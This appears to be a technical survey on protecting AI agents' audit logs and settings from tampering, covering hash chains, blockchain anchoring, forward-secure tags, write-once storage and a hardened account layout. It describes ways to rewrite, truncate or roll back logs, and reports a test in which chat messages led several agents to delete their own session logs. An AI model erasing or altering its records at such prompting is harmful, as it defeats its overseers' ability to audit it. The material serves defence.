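Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, whether a person approved, what the harness executed and what changed. It also records the sources and code involved and any agent that delegated the task. It links these events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of, say, 100. The root $M_t$ of batch $t$ then goes into a second chain,

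$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1}),$$

and the recorder sends $R_t$ to the blockchain with a hash of the previous value. The blockchain adds the time and the sender's account. If the sender later submits a different value for the same batch, the first one counts and the second is evidence of misbehaviour. This avoids the mistake of replaceable anchors.

The system's median time per event is 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain JSON logging, so it adds about 27. The figure of about 48 microseconds given in the abstract as added time is actually the total. About one event in a hundred takes 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then prepares and signs a blockchain transaction. These delays would not be noticeable beside an ordinary tool call. Storage grows from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The main test used synthetic events, and a replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed a similar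 pattern.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work per anchor in 100 transactions on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a second-layer network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. At those prices, anchoring once a minute would cost nearly $10,000 a day on Ethereum and about $3.30 a day on the second layer.

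In the tamper tests, the researchers edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone caught 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those to the last event, and adding Merkle trees raised this to 100%. These can't have been full rewrites, because a chain without an anchor would accept those. The test closest to a full rewrite was a fork, in which a second recorder produced a different but internally valid continuation. The chain and the trees detected none of the ten forks, while comparison with the anchored roots detected all ten, so only the anchor worked against a competent attacker.

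The recorder's stated limits are substantial. It misses any action that bypasses it and, like CUSTOS, protects only entries made before the attacker took over the machine. An operator can also delay anchoring, and only an outside observer who expects regular anchors would notice.

### NovaFabric

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) combines most of the alternatives to a blockchain. It packages each agent run as a "capsule", a folder with the model calls, tool calls, environment and other records. It signs the capsule, obtains an RFC 3161 timestamp and enters the capsule in a Merkle log. Independent witnesses then sign the log's heads to prevent split views. An auditor who kept an earlier head can prove that a logged capsule has disappeared, but cannot use the log to detect a capsule that was never entered.

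In tests, verification rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and every call through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. But its records were only about 65% complete when measured against everything that each of ten scenarios should have produced. The evaluation also found three streams of events that the software had silently failed to record, a fault since fixed. An anchor would not have revealed these missing events, just as it would not have revealed SafeClaw's lost entries.

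Recording also slows the agent, but the slowdown varied too much on the test machine to give one reliable figure. In a larger experiment, 314 machines sent capsules to one server. The server lost none but never handled more than 61.6 requests a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. If anchors waited that long in a queue, an agent writing five entries a second would have 134 more entries exposed.

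NovaFabric is designed so that recording never holds up the agent. The agent's process writes unsigned events to a local queue, and a separate collector signs them later. If the queue fills up, NovaFabric drops or summarises events. This design keeps a failed log server from stopping the agent, but it rules out making a payment wait for a receipt. An attacker who can write to the queue can also change events before the collector signs them.

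Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls the whole implementation experimental. There are no measured results for the witness signatures, and no independently written verifier has yet checked an exported capsule. Anyone who holds the signing key can still sign a false capsule that passes every check.

### The case for and against a blockchain

The case for a blockchain is strongest when two organisations disagree about what an agent did and never chose a neutral party to hold the evidence. If one of them had been anchoring its log to a public chain, a court could check the log without trusting either side. The anchors would also survive the failure of any one company. Bindschaedler and colleagues claim that no other mechanism they considered offers this without prior agreement.

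Their experiment doesn't test that claim, because it includes no other kind of anchor. The parties also still need some prior agreement. A verifier has to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, because an operator that never committed to one could anchor two different histories from two accounts and later reveal whichever suited it. The parties also have to arrange for someone to keep the events and proofs, since the chain stores neither.

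Blockchain timestamps are also easy to misread. Brömme, who favours blockchain anchoring, explains that an anchor shows only that a record existed by the time the chain confirmed it. Fees, batching or network delays can put two agents' anchors in the opposite order to their actions, so the log needs its own sequence numbers. A compromised harness can also anchor false events. Both problems affect every anchor service, including blockchains.

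Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They say that a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler where two parties have already agreed on an auditor. An even simpler option for companies whose agents regularly deal with each other is to exchange signed heads every few minutes and keep the ones they receive. Neither company could then rewrite its log without contradicting a head the other holds. A public chain is worth its cost mainly when a future dispute is with someone the operator has never dealt with.

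## Signing files and log entries, and where to keep the key

A signature protects a log only if the attacker can't produce a valid one. Suppose the harness signs every log entry with a private key that it reads from a file in the user's home directory. A malicious dependency running as the same user can read that file too. It can then rewrite the entry that records its own installation, recompute the hashes that follow, and sign the changed entries with the stolen key. All the signatures will be valid, and an auditor who trusts them may examine this log less closely than an unsigned one.

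Encrypting the key file rarely helps. If the harness starts unattended, the password has to be on the same machine, so the attacker can usually read the password or take the decrypted key from the harness's memory.

### Where the key can go

A separate signing process runs under its own account and accepts requests from the harness. Malware with the user's rights can't read its key, but root can. A hardware key, such as a USB token or the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most modern PCs, makes signatures internally and never releases the private key. A remote signer runs on another machine, so even root on the agent's machine can't copy its key.

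| Place | Who can copy the key | Who can get false signatures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the harness reads | Any process running as the same user | The same processes, and anyone they give the key to | None |
| Separate signing process | Root | Any process that can send it requests | One more account and service to maintain |
| Hardware key | Nobody, unless they break the device | Any process that can use the device | Slow signing, and replacing a lost device |
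| Remote signer | Whoever controls the remote machine | Anyone with the harness's login | Network delays and outages |

Whether an attacker copied the key or only used it matters most after they are removed from the machine. An attacker who could only send signing requests can no longer sign, but one with a copy can sign from anywhere until every checker stops accepting the matching public key.

Hardware can be too slow to sign every entry. Paccagnella and colleagues measured a TPM that took 734 milliseconds to produce a signed statement. An agent that writes five entries a second would need about 3.7 seconds of signing for each second of work, so it would have to sign in batches.

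### A signer that signs whatever it receives

An attacker can get a forged log entry signed even if the key never leaves its device. The device normally receives only a 32-byte hash, so it cannot check whether the hash comes from a real log entry. A process that can reach the device can therefore rewrite the log and have it signed. Requiring the user to touch the device before it signs helps only a little, because malware can wait until the user expects a request and then submit its own.

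A log signer can offer more protection if it stores the number and hash of the last entry it signed, and signs only the entry that comes next. If the log has 999 entries, an attacker with the harness's rights can still get a false entry 1,000 signed, but can't get a second signature for entry 250. An auditor who asks the signer for its latest number will also notice if entries are missing from the end of the log. The signer has to keep this record out of the attacker's reach.

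The signer should also use different keys for logs and settings, or include the purpose in the data it signs, so that a settings file signed as a log entry won't be accepted as signed settings.

### Signing configuration

Configuration is easier to protect than a log because it changes less often. The private key never has to be on the agent's machine, which needs only the public key for checking. A signed version of the known-good list could work like this:

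1. On another machine, an administrator reviews the files and lists their paths and hashes, with a version number and the name of the agent that will use them.
2. The administrator signs the whole list and sends it to the agent's machine with the files.
3. Before starting the harness, the launcher checks the signature. It refuses a list with a missing or invalid signature.
4. The launcher checks the agent's name and compares the version with a stored minimum.
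5. It reads the files into memory, checks their hashes, raises the minimum to the new version and passes those same bytes to the harness.

The agent's account must not be able to replace the launcher, the public key or the minimum version. If the attacker may have root, another machine has to do the checking, or hardware has to verify the launcher before it runs.

A stored minimum version stops an attacker from replacing a strict June configuration with a permissive one signed in March. If the March configuration is version 4 and the June configuration is version 7, the launcher rejects version 4 once the minimum is 7. But an attacker who can edit the file that holds the minimum can change it back to 4 and load the March configuration. To return to the March settings legitimately, the administrator signs them again as version 8.

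If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine a strict settings file from June with an instruction file from March, and both signatures would still be valid. One signature over the whole list of file hashes prevents this. The list should also have an expiry date. Otherwise, an attacker who blocks updates can keep the agent on version 7 after version 8 has removed a dangerous permission.

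A valid signature shows who signed the files but doesn't show that they are safe. An administrator can sign a malicious hook without noticing it, and a malicious commit in the August worm attack carried GitHub's "verified" badge.

### Limiting the damage when a key leaks

The harness has to authenticate log entries continually, so the log key can't stay offline like the configuration key. Forward security limits what an attacker can do with a stolen log key. Paccagnella and colleagues credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this goal for audit logs, in a 1997 report.

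The method uses a new key for every entry. A verifier on another machine generates a random key $k_0$, keeps it, and gives the harness $k_1 = H(k_0)$. For entry $e_i$, the harness computes the tag

$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_{k_i}(i, e_i).$$

It then computes the next key, $k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$, and erases $k_i$. The verifier can calculate every key from $k_0$ and check every tag. Someone who steals a key can calculate later keys but not earlier ones, because reversing the hash is infeasible.

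Suppose an attacker takes over the machine just after the harness has tagged entry 999. The only key left is $k_{1000}$.

| What the attacker tries | Keys needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change entry 250 | $k_{250}$ | Fails, because they would have to reverse the hash 750 times |
| Swap entries 400 and 401 | $k_{400}$ and $k_{401}$ | Fails |
| Write a false entry 1,000, 1,001 and so on | $k_{1000}$ and later keys | Works |
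| Delete entries 801 to 999 | None | The remaining 800 tags still pass |

Which entries an attacker can forge depends on when they first get a key, not on when they edit the log. Malware that copied $k_{200}$ and then waited can forge everything from entry 200 onward.

Erasing a key can also leave copies behind. Solid-state drives often write new data to a different place and leave the old data for a while, and a backup may contain yesterday's key. The harness should keep the current key in memory where possible. If it has to save the key for a restart, it should use storage that backups and snapshots don't include.

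*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a logging scheme for a machine that an attacker might capture. The scheme keeps the attacker from reading entries written before the capture, so it would suit agent logs that contain passwords or private messages. However, ordinary tools can't search the log without the keys.

As with any MAC, the verifier could also forge the log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public keys to separate creating a log from verifying it. With such a scheme, the harness signs entries with private keys that it later erases, and an auditor needs only the public keys. Signing can be slow. Paccagnella and colleagues measured about 32 milliseconds per entry for a later signature scheme. That is far too slow for an operating system that records thousands of events a second, but an agent writing five entries a second would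 spend only about 16% of its time on signatures.

### Truncation and the running tag

The attacker can delete entries 801 to 999 without a key, but the log will fail verification if the harness then keeps writing to it. The harness would tag the next entry with $k_{1000}$, while the verifier would expect $k_{801}$. The attacker can't write a replacement entry because they don't have $k_{801}$. They can only leave the log ending at entry 800 and hope the verifier believes it stopped there.

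A running tag prevents this. The harness replaces the separate tags with one aggregate tag that covers every entry so far:

$$a_i = \mathrm{MAC}_{k_i}(a_{i-1}, e_i).$$

After computing $a_i$, the machine erases $a_{i-1}$ and $k_i$. To pass off the first 800 entries as the whole log, the attacker needs $a_{800}$, but the machine contains only $a_{999}$, and recomputing $a_{800}$ would require erased keys. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019), in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, trace this idea to Ma and Tsudik's work on aggregate authentication.

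The running tag also protects entries in the exposure window, so an attacker who arrives before the next anchor can't change them undetected. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) uses a similar combination for smart devices with unreliable connections. Each device sends hashes of its log entries to a trusted outside service, together with a value from a continuous hash chain. The next submission reveals any change made to entries while they were waiting on the device. The service stores only about 8 KB per device per hour, however many entries the device writes.

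### Sealing in systemd's journal

Many Linux machines already include a form of forward security. The journal in systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions, has offered Forward Secure Sealing since 2012. An administrator turns it on with `journalctl --setup-keys`. The command stores a sealing key on the machine and displays a verification key to keep elsewhere.

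By default, the sealing key changes every 15 minutes rather than with every entry. An agent writing five entries a second produces 4,500 in that time, and an attacker who gets root can rewrite those made under the current key. The administrator can shorten the interval, but this takes more processing. Sealing covers only what reaches the journal, so it doesn't protect a JSON file that the harness writes itself.

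Three vulnerability records from 2023 describe flaws in systemd 253. An attacker could change past entries in a sealed file and still pass verification (CVE-2023-31439), truncate the file and resume sealing without causing an error (CVE-2023-31438), or hide sealed entries from some views (CVE-2023-31437). According to the records, the developers reportedly denied that any of these was a security vulnerability. The flaws are in systemd's file format and checks, not in the idea of erasing old keys. But sealing fails at its purpose if an attacker can edit sealed entries undetected, so an administrator shouldn't rely on a "pass" from an affected version.

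### Faked crashes

A power cut can keep the newest log entries from reaching the disk, or stop the machine between deleting one key and saving the next. Verifiers usually accept some missing data so that they don't flag these logs as forgeries.

An attacker can exploit this by deleting the incriminating entries, the current key and the running tag, then crashing the machine. As Avizheh and colleagues report, Blass and Noubir showed in 2017 that existing secure logs were vulnerable to this attack. Blass and Noubir's system, SLiC, encrypts the entries and shuffles their order, so an intruder can't tell which ones are recent.

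Shuffling fails against an insider who can watch the log file. The insider saves a copy, waits for more entries, then restores the old copy, deletes the keys and crashes the machine. The restored file is a genuine earlier version of the log, so nothing inside it looks wrong.

Avizheh and colleagues add a second key that changes at random, on average once every $m$ entries. A real crash is unlikely to destroy both keys. The surviving slow key shows roughly how far the log had progressed, which can expose a file that stops much too early. Let $c$ be the number of entries that a normal crash can lose. If an attacker removes $c + \ell$ entries and leaves the slow key alone, they go undetected with a probability of at most

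$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{\ell} \times \frac{1}{\lfloor c/m \rfloor + 1}.$$

The test computer could write 500 events a second and might hold them for 30 seconds before saving them, so a crash could lose about 15,000. The researchers set both $m$ and $c$ to about 16,000. At those values, an attacker who removes 1,000 more entries than a normal crash would lose has up to a 47% chance of going undetected. If the attacker removes 100,000 more than a crash would lose, the chance falls to about 0.1%. A smaller $m$ catches small deletions sooner but makes a real crash more likely to destroy both keys. Adding more slow keys reduces that risk.

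Most agents write so few entries that the harness can avoid much of this problem by forcing each entry onto the disk before it runs the next tool. A normal crash should then lose only an entry or two, and the verifier can treat any larger gap as suspicious. The two-key scheme is also fast enough for agents. It recorded about 26,000 events a second on a desktop computer and 3,200 on a Raspberry Pi.

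### Restored snapshots and hardware counters

The two-key scheme assumes that the attacker can't copy the keys before taking over the machine. A snapshot of a virtual machine breaks this assumption, because it can capture the log, the keys and the running tag together. Restoring the snapshot brings back a state that was once valid, so no check of that state alone can detect the rollback.

Restoring a snapshot also brings back erased keys. If the snapshot dates from entry 600, the restored machine contains $k_{600}$, and an attacker who gets in can forge entries 600 to 999. The verifier should therefore issue a new starting key after every legitimate restore.

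An anchor with a higher entry count exposes the rollback. A hardware counter, which can increase but never decrease, can also expose it. The program saves the counter's value with its state, then compares the saved value with the counter when it restarts. If the counter is at 12 and the saved state has 11, the state is old. The counter must be in hardware that the snapshot doesn't copy, since restoring a virtual machine may also roll back its simulated TPM.

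Paccagnella and colleagues report that the counters in Intel's SGX, the enclave technology behind CUSTOS, can wear out after about a million updates. An earlier system, SGX-Log, updated its counter every 50 entries, so an agent writing five entries a second would reach a million updates in less than four months. CUSTOS updates the counter only once per startup and keeps the current state in enclave memory between restarts.

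When CUSTOS shuts down normally, it saves its state with the current counter value. If an attacker kills it or restores an older state, the saved value won't match the counter at the next start, and CUSTOS reports an error. A power cut causes the same error, so an administrator has to look for other evidence, such as records from the power supply, to distinguish it from an attack. Treating every crash as suspicious avoids the faked-crash problem and is reasonable for a server, but it is inconvenient on a laptop that often runs out of battery.

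### What CUSTOS achieved

CUSTOS is fast because its enclave adds each event to a running hash and signs the hash only when another machine requests an audit. Adding an event takes 0.92 microseconds, so CUSTOS could process more than a million events a second, compared with 1,266 for SGX-Log on the same hardware. In application tests, CUSTOS added less than 2% to the running time in four cases and 6.4% in a test that used every processor core.

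Paccagnella and colleagues also replayed a recorded attack on one of 100 cloud machines, each of which audited four others every ten seconds. When the attacker erased the log, other machines already had copies of all but the last two seconds. An audit detected the tampering three seconds later. The machines only simulated SGX, so the experiment tested the auditing method but not the hardware protection.

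Users of CUSTOS have to trust Intel's hardware and the code inside the enclave. Intel has since dropped SGX from its newer desktop and laptop processors, so the original design is poorly suited to an agent on a personal computer. Events also take a short time to reach the enclave, so an attacker who gains root quickly enough may be able to delete the event that shows how they did it.

### Nitro

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system that closes this gap without special hardware. Nitro uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Nitro tags each recorded system call (a program's request to the kernel, such as opening a file) as it happens. It then immediately replaces the key, so the key for the incriminating event is gone by the time the attacker has root.

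Nitro keeps a running tag, like the one above, but combines the individual tags with XOR, a simple bitwise operation written $\oplus$:

$$T_i = T_{i-1} \oplus \mathrm{MAC}_{k_i}(e_i).$$

With only one tag for the whole log, a failed check wouldn't show where the tampering began. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, saved every running tag beside its entry, but an attacker could then cut the log at entry 800 and present the saved $T_{800}$ as the latest tag. Nitro occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the running tag, $T_i \oplus x_i$, where $x_i$ is a secret value that it also erases. The auditor, who holds the initial secrets, recomputes these copies, and every entry up to the last matching copy is unaltered.

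Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so cores don't have to wait for one another. On the 36-core test machine, the secrets took up about 1.2 KB, compared with 3.2 MB for KennyLoggings. A smaller secret is harder to steal through side channels such as memory timing.

Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of other systems in stress tests, and 2 to 10 times lower with ordinary applications. Under heavy load, it lost at most 2.2% of log data, while QuickLog2, the fastest earlier tamper-evident system, lost 31% to 98%. In 20 repetitions of tests based on two known attacks, Nitro detected every alteration and correctly identified the untouched entries. It saved an encrypted tag for every entry in those tests, which it doesn't normally do, so it would locate tampering less precisely with its normal settings.

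If a full buffer drops even one entry after Nitro has tagged it, the final tag will fail just as if an attacker had deleted the entry. An auditor would need a record of dropped entries to tell accidental loss from deletion, and that record would need protection too.

Nitro relies on the kernel being uncompromised until the takeover, on overwritten keys being unrecoverable, and on a trusted machine checking the logs. It can't stop an attacker from wiping the disk. Its log might show that an agent's harness started a shell and opened a file, but not which prompt led to this or whether a person approved it, so the harness still needs its own log. The harness could use the same running tag and encrypted copies for that log, preferably in a logging process that runs under a separate account so that malware with the user's rights can't read the current key.

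## Restricting writes and using write-once storage

A failed tag check shows that someone deleted log entries, but it can't restore them. Restricting who can write to a log can keep its entries intact, and restricting who can write to settings and instructions can stop a harmful edit before the agent acts on it. Every restriction lasts only until the attacker gains the power to remove it, so its value depends on who has that power.

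### How agents protect their logs in practice

Most agents write a simple JSON log that malicious skills or tools can overwrite, according to Pirch and colleagues. They tested OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw with an attacker who could send the agent chat messages but had no access to its machine. They gave each agent a secret, which ended up in its session log, and then asked the agent to delete the log's contents. The attack succeeded against OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw within three attempts. Changing the language model made little difference, as the attack worked on IronClaw with all four models tried and on OpenClaw with three of them, including GPT-5.5.

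The attack on Nanobot failed, but the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which works only on Linux and is off by default. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container, with the configuration built into the container image and some paths read-only. Attempts to change its configuration failed, but the attack on its log succeeded. A settings file can stay read-only while the agent runs, whereas some program has to write to the log.

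Pirch and colleagues propose that only the agent's runtime, which corresponds to the harness, be able to write to the log, and that the storage be append-only or tamper-evident. They also recommend logging selectively and limiting who can read the log, because it may contain private data. For the harness to be the only writer, the tools must run under a different account, because file permissions apply to whole accounts.

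### Restrictions on the agent's machine

Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities, and an ordinary root process has all of them. The manual page *capabilities(7)* lists what each one permits. The table lists the measures from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Strongest attacker it stops | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions, with the harness's account as owner | A process under another ordinary account | The owner, or root |
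| Separate account for the log writer | A process running as the harness's user | Root |
| Read-only mount | A process running as the harness's user | A process with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` |
| Mandatory access control | A root process that the rules confine | Anyone who can change the rules or the kernel |
| Append-only attribute | A root process without `CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE` | A process with that capability |
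| Copy on another machine | Root on the agent's machine | The other machine's administrator |
| Write-once storage in its strict mode | The operator, for entries already stored | Nobody before the expiry date, except by deleting the whole cloud account |

File permissions achieve little if the harness's account owns the log, because any process running under that account can restore its own write permission. A separate log writer fixes this. This small program runs under its own account, which owns the log and the folder containing it. The harness sends entries to the log writer, and the kernel identifies the account that sent each message. A process needs the capability `CAP_SETUID` to forge that information. Malware with the harness's rights can still send false entries, but it can't change old ones.

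A read-only mount makes a whole folder unwritable, whatever the permissions on the files inside. It suits settings, instructions and the harness program. Because it covers the whole folder, it also stops an attacker from creating a new settings file, as code in Claude Code's sandbox once could. A process with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` can remount the folder as writable, so an administrator shouldn't give the agent's container this capability for convenience. So many operations depend on it that the manual page suggests calling it "the new root". The administrator also has to check that the same files can't be written through another path.

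With mandatory access control, the administrator writes rules about which programs may write to which files, and a file's owner can't relax them. SELinux and AppArmor are common implementations on Linux. A rule can let the log writer add to the log and block every other process, including a root process that the rules confine. Such a rule won't stop an intruder with full root access, who can replace the rules or load code into the kernel. Rules for the agent's tools are hard to write, because a coding agent may have a good reason to run almost any program. They are easier to write for programs with one fixed job, such as the log writer.

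### The append-only attribute

The command `chattr +a` makes a file append-only, which means programs can open it for writing only to add data at the end, according to the command's manual page, Card and Ts'o's *chattr(1)* (2025). The restriction applies even to root, according to Ubuntu's copy of the Linux manual. But a process with `CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE` can clear the attribute, and an ordinary root process has that capability. An intruder with root can therefore clear the attribute with one command and then edit an append-only log.

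The attribute is more useful against root processes that lack the capability. An administrator can remove that capability from a service's bounding set, which limits the capabilities that programs started by the service can gain. A process that can load kernel modules or write directly to the disk can still bypass the attribute.

Setting the append-only attribute doesn't affect programs that already have the file open, according to *chattr(1)*. Malware that opened the log beforehand can keep overwriting it, so the administrator should set the attribute before any other program can open the file. Some file systems don't support the attribute. It also interferes with log rotation, because Linux doesn't allow an append-only file to be renamed. A small root-owned job can create a new append-only file each day, so that the rotation program doesn't need the power to clear the attribute. A log in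 an SQLite database, such as OpenFang's, can't use the attribute because SQLite rewrites parts of the file.

The related immutable attribute, `chattr +i`, can protect settings files by blocking changes, deletion and renaming, though a process with the same capability can remove it. Another Linux feature, fs-verity, makes a file unwritable and checks all data read from it against a hash of the whole file. An attacker who can write to the folder could still replace the file, so the launcher also has to check that the hash is the expected one.

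### Getting entries off the machine

An intruder with root can undo every restriction on the agent's own machine, so the entries also need to be copied to another machine. The copy would show what entry 250 originally contained, whereas an anchor would reveal only that it had changed. As with anchors, the sender's login should be able to add data but not delete or replace it.

Log entries that haven't left the machine are still at risk. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) presents a system designed to shorten this delay on machines that record important system calls. Such a machine can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second, and waiting for each one to reach safe storage would slow it too much. Ordinary systems therefore send entries in batches, often after tens of seconds, but an attacker can clear their traces within a few hundred milliseconds.

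HardLog sends entries to a small separate computer connected by USB. This device accepts new entries but deletes old ones only on an authenticated command from the administrator. HardLog treats 11 system calls as critical, mainly those that start programs or change permissions. Before one of these calls can run, every waiting entry must reach the device. Another 33 system calls, such as those that read files, can run immediately, and their entries follow within a maximum delay of

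$$d = 2t_b + c.$$

Here $t_b$ is the longest time to send a full buffer and receive confirmation, and $c$ is the longest time to interrupt other work. The factor of two covers an entry that arrives just after transmission of the previous buffer begins.

With a 1 MB buffer, $t_b$ was about 6 milliseconds. To test the limit, Ahmad and colleagues ran 12 threads that produced entries as fast as possible and repeated this 1,000 times. The delay stayed below 15 milliseconds in every run. A 10 MB buffer raised the maximum to 83 milliseconds. Across the applications tested, HardLog slowed programs by 6.3% on average, compared with 9.5% for Linux's standard audit system. HardLog's effect varied widely between applications, and the database Redis ran 48% slower.

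The prototype HardLog device cost $120. Its protection depends on the operating system behaving correctly until the takeover and on nobody physically attacking the device. The administrator's connection to the device runs through the monitored machine, so an intruder can block it. The entries remain safe, but somebody may have to collect them in person. HardLog is still a research design, and the code repository that Ahmad and colleagues published has been read-only since August 2025.

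An agent can use the same idea without the hardware, because it writes far fewer entries. Suppose another machine takes 50 milliseconds to confirm an entry. An agent that writes five entries a second and waits for each confirmation would be waiting a quarter of the time. If it waits only for critical entries, and one entry in 50 is critical, the wait falls to 5 milliseconds per second of work. The log writer should hold the unconfirmed entries, because malware running as the harness's user might be able to change them in the harness's memory.

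### How write-once storage works

The administrator of a second machine can delete the copies stored there. Write-once storage rejects deletion requests until a set date. Amazon's cloud storage service, S3, offers this through a feature called Object Lock. S3 stores each file as an object in a container called a bucket, and a bucket with Object Lock keeps every version of an object. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two ways to lock a version.

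A retention period locks a version until a set date. According to AWS, the shortest period is one day, and its *Object Lock considerations* gives a maximum of 100 years. A legal hold has no end date and lasts until someone with the right permission removes it. An operator who discovers a break-in can place a legal hold on the relevant entries so that they don't expire during the investigation.

Each retention period uses one of two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can shorten the period or delete the version early. The request must include an explicit override, but Amazon's web console adds it automatically, so an administrator with the permission may not notice the lock. Governance mode is useful for trying out settings, but an intruder who takes over such an administrator's login can remove its protection. In compliance mode, not even the root user of the AWS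 account can shorten the period or delete the version early. The only way to remove the version early is to delete the whole account.

An administrator can set a default retention mode and period for every new object in the bucket. The agent's upload login shouldn't have permission to set retention, because anyone using it could then override the default, for example by uploading entries with a one-day lock. The administrator can also set a minimum retention period in the bucket's policy. The retention period should be longer than a break-in might go unnoticed, because anyone with delete rights can remove a version after its lock expires.

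Storing small log entries is cheap. Suppose the service charges 2.3 cents per gigabyte each month and half a cent per 1,000 uploads. An agent that writes five 500-byte entries a second produces 216 MB a day. With one-year retention, it eventually stores about 79 GB, which costs $1.81 a month. Uploading a batch every ten seconds adds about $1.30 a month, while uploading each entry separately adds about $65. If the harness logs full tool outputs and the average entry grows to 50 KB, storage alone costs about $181 a month.

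In compliance mode, the operator can't delete entries early to save money or to remove a password that the harness logged by mistake. An attacker with the upload login can also increase the storage bill by adding large files that nobody can delete for a year.

### What write-once storage leaves open

Like an anchor, a lock covers only what the sender uploaded. The bucket preserves false entries along with true ones, and it has no copy of an entry that never arrived.

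New objects can also hide old ones. Suppose the log writer uploads entries 300 to 349 as `log-000300`, and an attacker then uploads a false file with the same name. S3 stores the false file as a new version and keeps the locked original. A reader who requests `log-000300` without specifying a version gets the false file.

An attacker with delete permission can also make the object look deleted to an ordinary reader by sending a delete request that doesn't name a version. S3 reports success and adds a delete marker, but the locked version is still there, and requests to delete it fail. Delete markers have no write-once protection, so an attacker can later remove one to hide the attempt.

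A verifier should list every version and delete marker. If the log writer never reuses a name, a second version is a reason to investigate. The verifier also has to check each version against the hash chain rather than trust the oldest, because an attacker can upload a false file under a name that the log writer hasn't used yet.

An intruder who gets control of the AWS account, or an operator who wants to destroy the record, could destroy the whole bucket by closing the account. S3 can automatically copy locked objects to another bucket, which should be in an account that different people control. AWS also warns that locked objects may become unreadable if someone deletes the encryption key. An operator might use this to erase private data, but anyone who can delete the key can also destroy the evidence.

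### A layout for one machine

The following layout is for a Linux machine that runs one agent and uploads its log to a locked bucket. The harness runs as `agent`, its tools as `agent-tools`, the log writer as `agent-log`, and the approval service as `agent-approve`. A rule lets the harness start commands as `agent-tools` but not as any other account.

| Files | Owner | What the harness may do | What the tools may do |
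|---|---|---|---|
| Harness program, settings, instructions and hook scripts | Root, on a read-only mount | Read and run | Read |
| Provider keys | `agent` | Read | Nothing |
| Transcripts, saved state and memory | `agent` | Read and write | Nothing |
| Project workspace | `agent-tools` | Read | Read and write |
| Approval key, approval records and used numbers | `agent-approve` | Send requests | Nothing |
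| Local log | `agent-log`, with append-only files | Send entries | Nothing |
| Upload login for the bucket | `agent-log` | Nothing | Nothing |

The harness has to load instructions from the read-only folder and ignore any `AGENTS.md` in the workspace, where tools can write. The harness can't write to its settings, so clicking "always allow" no longer saves a permission, and an administrator has to make the change. Any program that makes payments keeps its own account.

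Each log entry takes this route:

1. Before running a tool, the harness sends an entry describing the planned action to the log writer.
2. The log writer checks the sender's account and adds an entry number, the time and the previous hash. It appends the entry to that day's file and forces it onto the disk.
3. For payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, the log writer uploads all waiting entries immediately. Otherwise, it uploads a batch every ten seconds. Each batch becomes a new object, which the bucket locks for a year in compliance mode.
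4. The log writer confirms that it has stored the entry, and the harness runs the tool. For the actions that need an immediate upload, it sends this confirmation only after the upload succeeds.
5. The harness logs the result in the same way.

Malware running as the harness could skip the wait in step 4, so the payment program should check the bucket directly for the planned payment, as it would check an anchor receipt.

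With this layout, a malicious build script running as `agent-tools` can damage the project but can't touch the agent's settings or log. Malware that gets the harness's rights can change the transcripts and memory, use the provider keys and send false log entries, but it can't change the settings, approve its own payments or edit earlier log entries.

An intruder with root can change everything on the machine and use the upload login, but can't alter entries already in the bucket. If an upload takes one second, up to 55 routine entries can be exposed to tampering before they reach the bucket. The operator can't shorten the locks on stored entries, but could close the AWS account or feed the log writer false entries from the start.

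Malware may be able to get around these restrictions through the developer's everyday account. If that account can become root without a password, so can a malicious package installed under it. If a password is required, malware may be able to capture it when the developer types it. Administrative changes should therefore come from an account that the developer doesn't use for everyday work.

### Comparison with anchoring alone

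| | Anchoring alone | Full layout |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with the harness's rights adds a start-up hook | No protection | The read-only mount blocks it |
| The same malware rewrites old log entries | The next check detects it, but the originals may be gone | The log writer's account blocks it |
| Root wipes the disk | The anchors show that entries are missing | The uploaded entries survive |
| Root adds false new entries | No protection | No protection |
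| Data that leaves the machine | Hashes and counts | Full log entries |
| Setup and upkeep | One small service and regular checks | Four extra accounts, a read-only mount, a locked bucket and administrator approval for updates |

Anchoring works with almost any harness. The full layout may require changes to the harness, because many agents are built to run their tools and edit their settings under one account. The full layout is worth the effort for an agent that handles money or works on a shared server. It is harder to justify for an assistant on one person's laptop, where every software update would need an administrator.

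A laptop user can get much of the benefit by putting the settings in a root-owned folder and uploading log entries to a locked bucket. The bucket can also serve as an anchor store if each uploaded batch includes the head and entry count, because S3 records when each version arrived. Without a separate log writer, malware running as the user could still change entries before they are uploaded and copy the upload login. It couldn't use that login to delete or change what the bucket already holds if the login can only add objects.

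## Testing the protection and acting on a failed check

One wrong setting can undo a careful layout without any visible sign. For example, a verifier might skip the anchors when it can't reach their store and still report success. The operator can find such mistakes by attacking a copy of the system.

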